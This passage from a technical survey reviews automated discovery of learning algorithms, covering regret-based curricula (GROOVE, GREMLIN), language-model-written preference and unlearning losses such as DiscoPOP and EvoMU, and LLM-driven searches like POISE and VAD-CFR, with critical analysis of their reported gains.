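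A simpler proposed score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. Training on high-scoring levels outperformed the regret-based methods in four environments. The score requires a clear definition of success, so it does not apply directly to games with many kinds of reward.

Choosing levels by regret can go wrong even when the regret is exact. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. A policy that happened to fit the level would always succeed, while the agent can only guess, so its regret stays high however long it trains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary can keep choosing such levels while the agent could still improve on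 others. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that a high-regret level may not be good to learn from. Estimating regret is also still an open problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds the existing estimates insufficient and proposes another.

### GROOVE and algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues applied these ideas to the discovery of learning rules in a method called GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design). The levels should now expose weaknesses in the learning rule itself, so each measurement of regret requires training an agent from scratch. This is one reason they chose level replay over a PAIRED-style adversary, which would need a great many such measurements.

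They also introduced a new estimate, algorithmic regret. On each level, one agent trains with the learned rule $\eta$ and another with a hand-designed algorithm, in this case A2C. The algorithmic regret is the difference between their final returns:

$$\text{AR}(\eta,\phi)=V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\eta),$$

where $V_\phi$ now stands for the return of the trained agent. The estimate doesn't depend on the accuracy of any value function, because it compares two returns that agents actually achieved.

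In the following invented example, the best possible return is 0.9 on every level except the one with the walled-off goal.

| Level | Return with A2C | Return with learned rule | Algorithmic regret | Regret against best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Very long maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Random rewards | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

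An adversary that minimized return would choose the walled-off goal or the very long maze. One that maximized regret against the best policy would also choose the very long maze, which neither A2C nor the learned rule can learn. One that maximized algorithmic regret would choose the short maze, where A2C, an ordinary learner, succeeds. It would give the lowest priority to the level with random rewards, because the learned rule already beats A2C there, although the rule's return could still rise by 0.3.

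GROOVE's learned rule has the same design as Learned Policy Gradient. The grid worlds vary in size, walls, starting position and episode length, and in the objects they contain. Each object has its own reward and its own probabilities of reappearing and of ending the episode. Meta-training repeats the following steps:

1. 512 agents train in parallel, each on its own level. Each makes five updates with the current rule, using 20 time steps of experience per update.
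2. The outer loop calculates the meta-gradient of the agents' returns and adjusts the rule. This step is the same as in Learned Policy Gradient.
3. When an agent's lifetime ends, GROOVE compares its final return with that of an A2C agent on the same level. It stores the level and its algorithmic regret in a buffer that holds up to 4,000 levels.
4. A new agent replaces the old one. Half the time it gets a level from the buffer, usually one with high regret, and otherwise a new random level.

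Jackson and colleagues first tested algorithmic regret without a changing curriculum. They ranked 10,000 new levels by a finished rule's algorithmic regret on each, then discovered new rules on the highest-ranked levels. These rules did better on MinAtar than rules discovered on the same number of random levels, and those discovered on five levels also beat rules from the handcrafted set. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, since larger sets had to include levels with lower regret.

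They then compared the full method, GROOVE, with Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). On unseen grid worlds, LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return almost three times as often as GROOVE, while on the easier half of these worlds the two did about equally well. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had trained both rules only on grid worlds, with settings tuned for LPG, so the choice of levels is a good explanation for the difference. Both still did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. On four ProcGen games, GROOVE won two, lost one and tied one, so its advantage is less certain outside Atari.

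### Why A2C was a better reference than perfection

In grid worlds, researchers can calculate the best possible return exactly, so Jackson and colleagues could also run GROOVE with true regret. To their surprise, algorithmic regret gave significantly better results than true regret on all four MinAtar games. Two estimates based on value errors beat random selection on only one game.

They attribute this to true regret ignoring learning time. True regret compares the learned rule with an imaginary algorithm that returns the best policy immediately, so it tends to select levels that are artificially hard for any real learner, like the very long maze in the table. A2C also fails on such levels, which is useful because it keeps them from being selected.

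To test this, Jackson and colleagues tried other reference agents. A2C and PPO both worked better than an expert or an agent that acted at random, and A2C worked best. Although A2C is not the stronger algorithm in general, it did better than PPO on grid worlds, particularly the difficult ones, and so was better at identifying hard levels that an agent could solve. They also point out that their learned rule can reproduce A2C's update but not some components of PPO, so PPO might select levels that the learned rule could never master. The results fit the explanation, but all come from grid worlds and MinAtar. It is unclear whether A2C would remain a good reference for a rule that had become much better than A2C.

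### GREMLIN and randomly generated games

GROOVE chooses its training environments from grid worlds, which people designed with particular difficulties in mind. For GREMLIN (November 2026), the independent researcher Gaspard instead generated its games with random neural networks. GREMLIN reports a single discovery run.

In each game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. One random network determines how each action changes the state, and two more determine the reward. One of these two assigns one action to each state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it takes a different one. The other scores the next state between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent may therefore have to give up some immediate reward to reach better states.

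Many random games are useless for learning, so Gaspard screened them. He trained two agents with Double DQN in each candidate game and kept the game only if both agents clearly beat repeating the best single action and following the best fixed cycle of actions. From the first 48 games that passed, he took sixteen: eight with the largest margins, four in which the agents also beat the strategy built into the reward, and four chosen at random. Unlike GROOVE's levels, this set stayed the same throughout discovery.

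Gaspard then followed DiscoRL's procedure with small agents, starting from a rule with random weights. After 225 million steps, new agents trained with the discovered rule did better on average than agents trained with the initial rule on all 26 test games. The test games were the 16 training games, four other generated games and six games designed by people. On the four unseen generated games, agents trained with the discovered rule scored on average 96% of the way from random play to DQN.

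It did less well on the human-designed games, averaging below DQN on all six. On Lunar Lander, the discovered rule raised the final return from −185 to 47, but DQN reached 188. On Breakout, the discovered rule reached 3.5, well below DQN. Results varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than with the initial rule.

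These results show that a rule can learn something from random games that transfers to games people made, which was far from obvious, but not that random games are a good substitute for those games. Gaspard had no comparison with a rule discovered on simple hand-designed games using the same compute, so the gains might be little evidence about neural games in particular. The discovery run was also far smaller than DiscoRL's, and the generated games have short episodes and frequent rewards, which leaves few opportunities to learn long-term planning. The screening may also have favoured DQN, because it used a close relative of DQN to determine which games were learnable.

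### What an adversary changes

When a curriculum adapts, the quantity that the outer loop maximizes at step $k$ is

$$F_k(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p_k}\big[V_\phi(\eta)\big],$$

where $p_k$ is the current distribution of levels. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes, the learner and the curriculum shape each other. In GROOVE, $p_k$ moves towards levels on which the rule trails A2C. But on any one level, A2C's return does not depend on $\eta$, so reducing the regret and raising the return call for exactly the same change to the rule. The adversary affects how much each level counts and leaves the measure of success on that level alone.

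The weighting of levels still matters. Suppose the best possible return is 1 on each of 100 levels. One rule scores 0.9 on 99 levels and zero on the other, and a second rule scores 0.8 on all 100. The first rule has the higher average, 0.89 against 0.80, but its largest regret is 1, while the second rule's is 0.2. A search on random levels would select the first rule, and an ideal regret-maximizing adversary would lead to the second. The designers made this change in the meta-objective, from average to worst-case performance, when they chose regret. GROOVE moves only partway toward the worst-case objective, because it uses estimated regret and continues to train on random levels.

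People also supplied the reference algorithm and the space of possible levels. GROOVE can vary the rewards for objects in a grid world, and nobody decided which states are good in one of Gaspard's games, so people need not write the rewards within a task by hand. The outer loop still treats more reward as better in every task, and it can select only from tasks that the generator can produce. A larger generator offers more tasks but doesn't remove this limit. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest automatic curricula over DiscoGen's billions of algorithm-discovery tasks, all of which combine datasets, program components and scores that people supplied.

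## Training losses written by a language model

Language models can also write the losses that train other language models. In 2024, GPT-4 wrote an early example, DiscoPOP, which is a loss for training models on preferences. The search that produced it ranked candidate losses using a language model's ratings.

### Preference data and the loss f(βρ)

Developers often make a language model more helpful by training it on pairs of answers. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual uses the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" as the preferred answer and "green" as the rejected one.

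Training starts from an existing model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference. If $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, then

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer than its reference does. At the start, the two models are identical and $\rho=0$. If training doubles the probability of "blue" and halves that of "green", $\rho$ is $\log 4\approx 1.39$. A large family of losses has the form $f(\beta\rho)$, averaged over the data, where $\beta$ is a positive constant.

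Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) derives its $f$ from an older two-stage method, which first fits a reward $r$ to the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to maximize $r$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\rho$, so the difference in reward can be computed from the model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. DPO makes the usual assumption that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. It then maximizes the probability of the observed preferences by minimizing $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$.

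Other methods keep $\beta\rho$ and change $f$:

| Method | $f(z)$ | Push towards the preferred answer as $z$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Weakens gradually but never stops |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Falls to zero at $z=1$, then reverses |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Stays constant up to $z=1$, then stops |

None of these losses depends on the absolute probability of the preferred answer. Dividing the probability of "blue" by two and that of "green" by eight also gives $\rho=\log 4$. According to Hugging Face, DPO in practice usually widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than preferred ones more likely.

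### How GPT-4 searched

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search for better losses. The first prompt contained the code and scores of four hand-designed losses: DPO (7.888), SLiC (7.881), IPO (7.84) and KTO (7.603). GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and a Python function. The function took the log-probabilities of both answers under both models as input, so GPT-4 could propose losses that were not of the form $f(\beta\rho)$.

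A unit test then checked the code, for instance that it returned one number per pair. If the test failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, the researchers used the new loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that could already follow instructions. They kept $\beta=0.05$ and all other settings fixed. Each run took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The trained model then answered the 80 multi-turn questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, and GPT-4 also rated these answers, from 0 to 10. The researchers included the average rating in the next prompt. They evaluated about 100 losses this way.

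In a smaller experiment on image classification, GPT-4 found worse loss functions and did not refine its ideas when the prompt left out the feedback scores.

A published log of one run shows that GPT-4's reasoning could be rough. Its first candidate scored 7.709, and GPT-4 wrote that this beat SLiC and IPO, although both had scored higher. It later tried label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of the given labels. A coding error set one group of targets to zero, so the loss was lowest at $\beta\rho\approx-0.2$, where the model slightly favours the rejected answers. The code passed the unit test and scored 6.425. GPT-4 took this faulty test as evidence that label smoothing might not suit preference training and moved on.

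Two valid candidates later, GPT-4 wrote one of the best losses of the search, the Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss, which multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 when $\rho\ge 0$ and by 0.45 when $\rho<0$. GPT-4's reason for the lower weight was that pairs on which the model strongly disagrees with the data could be outliers or errors.

### Results on MT-Bench and on other tasks

Lu and colleagues selected seven discovered losses that had beaten DPO on MT-Bench and tested them on other tasks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and a length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. In the summarization test, the judge compared the model's summaries of Reddit posts with ones that people had preferred. For every test except MT-Bench, the table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

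| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by the researchers | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DPO, official release of the same model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 | 13.58 | 85.34 |
| Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |
| Performance Adaptive Decay | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
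| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |

The loss with the highest MT-Bench score beat DPO by 0.090, but two models trained with the same DPO loss differed by 0.078. On AlpacaEval 2.0, that loss scored below DPO, and KTO, which had the lowest MT-Bench score in the table, scored above both. The search score was therefore a poor guide to how well a loss would do elsewhere. Picking the highest of about 100 noisy scores also inflates the winning score.

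DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out afterwards because it did consistently well on the other tasks and had an unusual shape, so those tasks are not a fully independent test of it. It beat DPO by 2 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a standard error of about 1 point on each figure. With length control, it was level with the official DPO model.

The best evidence for DiscoPOP comes from length-controlled comparisons with the model that training started from. The DiscoPOP model won 65.2% of these comparisons and the researchers' own DPO model won 63.3%, a gap several times the standard error. But the official DPO model won only 59.9%, so win rates may vary more between training runs than between the two losses.

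In summarization, DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO on three of four measures. In a movie-review task, the researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to write positive text and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. For $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP produced higher reward than DPO while keeping the model closer to the reference model.

DiscoPOP also had the lowest accuracy on held-out preference pairs among the four losses for which Lu and colleagues plotted it, meaning that it ranked the preferred answer first least often. The judge still rated its answers highly. The outer loop had selected losses by GPT-4's ratings, so agreement with the preference data mattered only as far as it raised those ratings.

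### The DiscoPOP formula

DiscoPOP blends DPO's loss with an exponential loss. With $z=\beta\rho$ and $\tau=0.05$, it is

$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}.$$

When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, the weight $\sigma(z/\tau)$ is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. When it strongly favours the preferred answer, the weight is close to one and the loss is almost the same as the exponential. Because the exponential is larger than DPO's loss, the combined loss has to rise somewhere between these two extremes.

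| $\beta\rho$ | $\rho$ when $\beta=0.05$ | DPO loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −10 | 0.974 | −0.62 | 0.974 | −0.62 |
| −0.119 | −2.4 | 0.754 | −0.53 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 0.847 | +0.78 |
| 0.072 | 1.4 | 0.658 | −0.48 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.474 | −0.38 | 0.607 | −0.61 |

Training raises $\rho$ where the slope of the loss is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. Every pair starts at $\rho=0$, where the DiscoPOP slope is positive. The first gradient points in the opposite direction to DPO's and is about 1.6 times as large, so it moves the model towards the rejected answers. A model that has doubled the probability of "blue" and halved that of "green" is still just below the loss's local maximum at $\rho=1.44$.

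Lu and colleagues describe the gradient at the start as negative, and two of their printed formulas contain sign errors. The formula above agrees with the code in their appendix and reproduces the loss values they report at the minimum and the maximum. The appendix labels the positions of these two points, −2.37 and 1.44, as values of $\beta\rho$, but they match the formula only as values of $\rho$.

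Training usually recovers from this start, probably because the hill is easy to cross at $\beta=0.05$. Reaching the top takes a change of 1.44 in the log-probabilities of whole answers. For answers of 200 tokens, that is less than 1% per token, and ordinary variation between batches could carry some pairs across. A pair that has crossed gets a push about $1+e^{-\beta\rho}$ times as strong as under DPO, and what the model learns from it may help with similar pairs.

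Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip might help by trapping pairs with unreliable labels. In the movie-review data, the 1.35% of pairs between the minimum and the maximum were close to ties, with an average sentiment difference of 0.98, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. But the pairs below the dip, about 6% of the data, were also close to ties, with an average difference of 1.14. This figure is a correction, because the published averages are consistent only if those for the pairs above and below the dip are swapped. The model had trouble ordering near-ties in general, and the dip may have little to do with it.

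### Failures at extreme values of β

GPT-4's original code used $\sigma(\rho)$ as the blending weight and ignored $\beta$, which made no difference during the search because $\beta$ was always 0.05. For the movie-review experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced that weight with $\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$ so that the loss would keep its shape when $\beta$ changed. Training still failed at $\beta\le 0.01$ and at $\beta\ge 2.5$.

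The formula suggests why. The hill is always at $\beta\rho=0.072$, so the value of $\rho$ there depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, the model has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 4 to cross the hill. At $\beta=0.01$, the factor is over 1,300, and the slope pushes the model back all the way up. The model trained with this setting wrote mostly negative reviews, although the training data favored positive ones, and Lu and colleagues think it was stuck in the dip.

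At $\beta=2.5$, the loss has a local maximum at $\rho=0.03$, and its slope with respect to $\rho$ at the start of training is 50 times as steep as at $\beta=0.05$. When $\beta$ was 2.5 or 5, the loss spiked and the models collapsed. Lu and colleagues suspect that the steep gradients caused this and suggest capping them.

This resembles the failure in the one-step example, with $\beta$ in place of the training length. GPT-4 received MT-Bench scores at only one $\beta$, and these did not penalize a loss for starting in the wrong direction. The DPO loss has a negative slope everywhere, so it cannot have this problem at any $\beta$.

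### Later preference losses

Hugging Face's training library now offers DiscoPOP as a loss. Its manual says DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three test tasks, but the summarization results do not support this. Independent tests seem scarce. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compares a new hand-designed method with DPO and two other losses, but not with DiscoPOP. The new method also penalizes the reference model's most likely answer, so its gains come from information outside the preference pair, which no choice of $f(\beta\rho)$ could use.

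In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) moved the search to a robot simulator, where they could measure the true reward without a judge model. A four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk on three legs from 1,280 pairs of recorded runs. The original robot scored 1,700 on this task, and one trained directly on the task scored 3,900. The researchers built the loss from small neural networks and used evolution strategies to maximize the robot's true reward after training.

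With 30% of the preference labels flipped at random, DPO scored 1,519. The best hand-designed method, plain imitation of the preferred runs, scored 2,049, and a loss evolved on data with this much noise scored 3,417. As with ML³, the outer loop had better information than the inner loop. The robots were trained on faulty labels, while the search had access to the reward those labels were supposed to reflect.

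Standard losses give the most weight to pairs the model gets wrong. The losses that Alfano and colleagues evolved kept updating the model, often more strongly, after it already favoured the preferred run. DiscoPOP and the Performance Adaptive Decay loss also shift weight towards pairs the model gets right, compared with DPO. Searches with very different methods and scores produced a similar feature, which is some evidence that it is useful. The feature makes sense when labels are noisy, because the pairs a model keeps getting wrong include many mislabelled ones.

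The most flexible of the evolved losses nevertheless did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the robot data covered most of the situations the robot could meet, whereas preference data cover only a tiny share of possible texts. They then wrote a loss by hand that starts with imitation and gradually switches to preferences:

$$-(1-\alpha_t)\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \alpha_t\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}-\gamma\Big),$$

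where $\alpha_t$ rises from about 0 to 1 during training and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the second term pushing for longer. The best of three schedules for $\alpha_t$ won 35%, 39% and 42% of comparisons with GPT-4 in three settings, against 31%, 38% and 33% for DPO. With length control, DPO was ahead in one of the three. As with Discovered Policy Optimisation, people could turn what a search had found into a simple formula, but here the formula transferred and the evolved losses did not.

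### EvoMU and losses for unlearning

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. The developer supplies a forget set and a retain set, and the loss has to lower the probability the model assigns to the forget set while protecting its performance on the retain set. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searched for such losses with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with only 4 billion parameters.

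Qwen wrote each loss as a Python function of four quantities: the average log-probabilities $z_f$ and $z_r$ of the forget and retain answers, and the same two averages under the original model. It also chose the number of training epochs (passes through the data). The score gave equal weight to how much the trained model forgot and how useful it remained. Qwen began with ten losses, wrote 25 variants of the best five, then wrote 30 variants of the best three of those, 65 in all. A search took 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

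On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the best loss for forgetting 5% of the authors removed almost all trace of them and left a usefulness score of 0.65. The best existing method scored 0.58. That loss was

$$1.2\,(z_f - z_f^{\text{ref}}) - (z_r - z_r^{\text{ref}}),$$

with seven epochs of training. The two reference terms do not depend on the parameters being trained, so they only add a constant and have no effect on the gradient. What remains is $1.2z_f-z_r$, which has the same form as gradient difference, an existing method that Batorski and Swoboda used as a baseline. The loss also has no minimum, because $z_f$ can fall without limit. The number of epochs that Qwen chose is therefore as important as the formula.

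The winning loss on WMDP, which tests whether a model has lost hazardous biological knowledge, has the same form with a weight of 1.5. It reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 25% while keeping 53% on a test of general knowledge. The gradient-difference baseline scored 27% on the hazardous questions and 26% on general knowledge. Batorski and Swoboda credit the reference terms with keeping the model stable, but those terms are constant and cannot do that, so the weight and the training length are more likely explanations. Batorski and Swoboda tuned the settings of the strongest existing loss on one benchmark, and it still fell short, but a comparison with gradient difference using Qwen's settings would have been more informative.

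For forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, Qwen wrote a loss with a new shape, $e^{z_f-z_f^{\text{ref}}}-0.6\,e^{z_r-z_r^{\text{ref}}}$. The reference terms do matter in this loss because they set how much each example counts, and the forget answers that the model still remembers best get the largest gradients. Batorski and Swoboda report the highest usefulness for this loss, but their table lists 0.58 for it and 0.59 for gradient difference. The new loss still offered a better trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, because the model trained with gradient difference had forgotten much less.

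Sampling losses from Qwen without evolving them was enough to match the best earlier results on the 5% task. Selection removed early candidates that made the model more likely to give the answers it was supposed to forget. The winning loss for the 5% task transferred reasonably well to the 10% task and to WMDP, but failed on long texts. On the *Harry Potter* books, its verbatim-memory score was 40, compared with zero for the loss evolved for that benchmark.

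Qwen had an easy format, with four inputs and one output. Goldie and colleagues tested three larger open models on DiscoBench, a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks that includes unlearning and designing optimizers, networks and other components. The models produced working solutions in only 52% to 66% of attempts, and the standard human-designed algorithms had a higher overall rating than any of them. The human-designed algorithms led the best model by 98 points on the datasets available to the models for experiments, and by 146 on unseen ones. The models tested were from 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026.

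## Reinforcement-learning algorithms written by language models

DiscoPOP is a single loss function inside a human-written training program. In reinforcement learning, the same method can change more of the algorithm, because the loss is only one of several parts that determine how reward changes the agent. *RLDISCOVER* lets a language model rewrite five parts of a working algorithm: how the agent processes observations, the targets for its value estimates, the loss on those estimates, the policy objective, and the exploration bonuses.

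A wider search has many more candidates. If the model offers ten versions of each of five parts, trying them one at a time takes 50 tests, but trying every combination takes 100,000. The parts also interact. For example, reusing data more often can help PPO but hurt a simpler algorithm. The searches therefore start by changing one part at a time and run more tests on the parts that have already brought gains. They then merge the best versions and let the model revise several parts together.

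Fully training 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search. Instead, every candidate first trains for 50,000 steps, the promising ones for 200,000, and five finalists for a million. This takes about 87 GPU-hours, but the short first test can eliminate algorithms that start slowly and end well, which is another case of short-horizon bias.

Such a search also benefits from a record of past attempts. A low score does not show why a program failed, and a program with a good part can score low because of a bad one. *RLDISCOVER* adds short written findings, including negative ones, to later prompts. None of its ablations (tests that remove one feature at a time) removed these notes, so it is unclear how much they help.

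### POISE

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system built around such a record that searches for better versions of GRPO. GRPO has a language model write several answers to the same problem and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO's clipping and a penalty for moving away from a reference model keep the changes small.

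For each algorithm, the archive stores the proposal, code, training curves, scores, a written reflection and a link to its parent, the earlier algorithm it modifies. At the start of each cycle, POISE chooses a parent based on its score, how different it is from other algorithms, and a statistical prediction of how good its descendants might be. Gemini 3 Pro then reads the parent's record, some strong or contrasting entries from the archive and some published literature, and writes several proposals, from which a screening step picks one.

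Gemini then implements the proposal in a shared training program and checks that the code matches the idea. POISE uses the new algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 mathematics problems and tests the trained model on six benchmarks. Gemini compares the results with those of the parent algorithm and writes a diagnosis of what helped or hurt, which can be used in later proposals.

Gemini made one such diagnosis of BN-GRPO, which scaled advantages across the whole batch of problems and scored 44.2 against GRPO's 47.8. It concluded that this scaling steadied training but weakened the signal from rare successes on hard problems. A search that kept only the top-scoring algorithms would have dropped BN-GRPO, but its child, AV-GRPO, scored 50.9, and its grandchild, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5, the best of the search.

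Xia and colleagues compared 50 pairs of parents chosen in the same round. In 26 pairs, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was better than the other parent's. This supports keeping weak candidates, but one would also expect it if the scores were mostly noise.

### The two discovered mechanisms

AV-GRPO's main change is analytic-variance scaling. It divides by

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\overline{R^2}-\bar R^{\,2}},$$

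where the bars denote averages over the group's rewards $R$, and it never lets the divisor fall below a set floor. If rewards are 0 or 1 and one answer in eight is correct, $\sigma$ is 0.33 and the correct answer's advantage is 2.65. If four are correct, each gets an advantage of only 1, so rare successes have more influence.

However, GRPO already does this. The average squared deviation from the mean equals the average square minus the square of the average, so the two formulas are the same apart from the floor and a tiny constant. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, a floor below 0.33 has no effect. The new scaling mostly undid BN-GRPO's change. AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a smaller bonus for randomness, and Xia and colleagues attribute its gain to the combination. The scaling formula can explain little of AV-GRPO's improvement over GRPO.

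Validity masking, the main addition in VM-AV-GRPO, prevents training from reinforcing wrong answers merely because other answers in the group are badly formatted. Suppose a badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1, a well-formatted wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1. In a group with four badly formatted answers, three well-formatted wrong ones and one correct one, the average reward is −0.375, so the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.54 and training makes them more likely. Validity masking calculates the average and standard deviation from the well-formatted answers only. The wrong answers then get −0.58 and the correct one +1.73, ignoring a small smoothing term, while badly formatted answers get a fixed penalty. VM-AV-GRPO also changed how answer length and randomness affect training, so nobody knows how much of its gain comes from the masking.

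### Where the 4.6 points come from

Xia and colleagues evaluated 64 algorithms, including GRPO, by a weighted average called "Overall", in which each of the two AIME competitions counts for 20% and each of the other four benchmarks for 15%. On the AIME and AMC competitions, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 random attempts is correct. On the other three benchmarks, the model gets one attempt at each problem.

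| Benchmark | GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 43.3 | +3.3 |
| AMC | 84.3 | 88.0 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.6 | +0.2 |
| Minerva | 24.6 | 24.3 | −0.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 35.3 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 47.8 | 52.5 | +4.6 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so most of the gain comes from the model solving five more problems at least once in 32 attempts. Its accuracy barely changed where it had only one attempt.

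The search used the Overall score to choose among dozens of algorithms, and the same score is the headline result. Although the model was not trained on the benchmark problems, selecting algorithms on them probably inflated the winning score, as in the search for DiscoPOP. Xia and colleagues tested only one model on these six benchmarks, and they acknowledge that transfer to other kinds of task remains an open question.

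In another experiment, they asked the system in plain language to favour algorithms that shorten answers without losing accuracy. The best of ten new variants cut the average length by 29% and raised the Overall score to 51.7, again on the same benchmarks. Four of the ten made answers longer, and one of those more than doubled the length. People could therefore redirect the search with a written instruction, but many of the proposed algorithms did not meet the new goal.

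### AlphaEvolve and games with hidden information

A score with an exact mathematical meaning removes some of these doubts. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used such a score in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They ran AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with a language model, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of their two searches, they tried to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method for games such as poker in which players have private information.

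CFR plays a game against itself many times. At each decision, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. These totals are called regrets, but they compare actions within a game, whereas GROOVE's regret compares learning algorithms. In the next round, CFR chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The strategy in any single round may be poor, so CFR returns the average strategy over all rounds.

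Exploitability measures how good that answer is by the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply while everyone else's strategy stayed the same. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. The games in the study were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and the algorithms involve no chance, so the scores contain no noise.

Gemini could rewrite how CFR adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. The search scored each program by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds of four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, a bidding game called Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The winner was Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR), which makes four main changes:

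- It quickly forgets negative regrets, multiplying them by 0.5 or less in every round, so an action that did badly early on can soon return. Positive regrets fade much more slowly.
- It counts the latest regret again, as a forecast of the next round, and raises the totals to the power 1.5, which favours the leading actions. Totals of 3 and 1 then give 84% and 16%.
- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average.
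- It adjusts the rate of forgetting and the weight of the forecast according to how large recent regrets have been, a measure of volatility.

Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with seven human-designed versions of CFR on the four training games and 14 test games. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest. Eleven of the 14 test games were other versions of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, so the comparison mostly tested transfer between related games.

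The researchers then removed parts of VAD-CFR to see which ones mattered. The table converts their results into the factor by which exploitability typically changed.

| Part removed | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | × 7 | × 1.07 |
| A 10% boost to positive regrets | × 9 | × 1.6 |
| Forecast and power of 1.5 | × 11 million | × 8 |
| Faster forgetting of negative regrets | × 16,000 | × 12 |
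| Delay before averaging | × 180,000 | × 100 |

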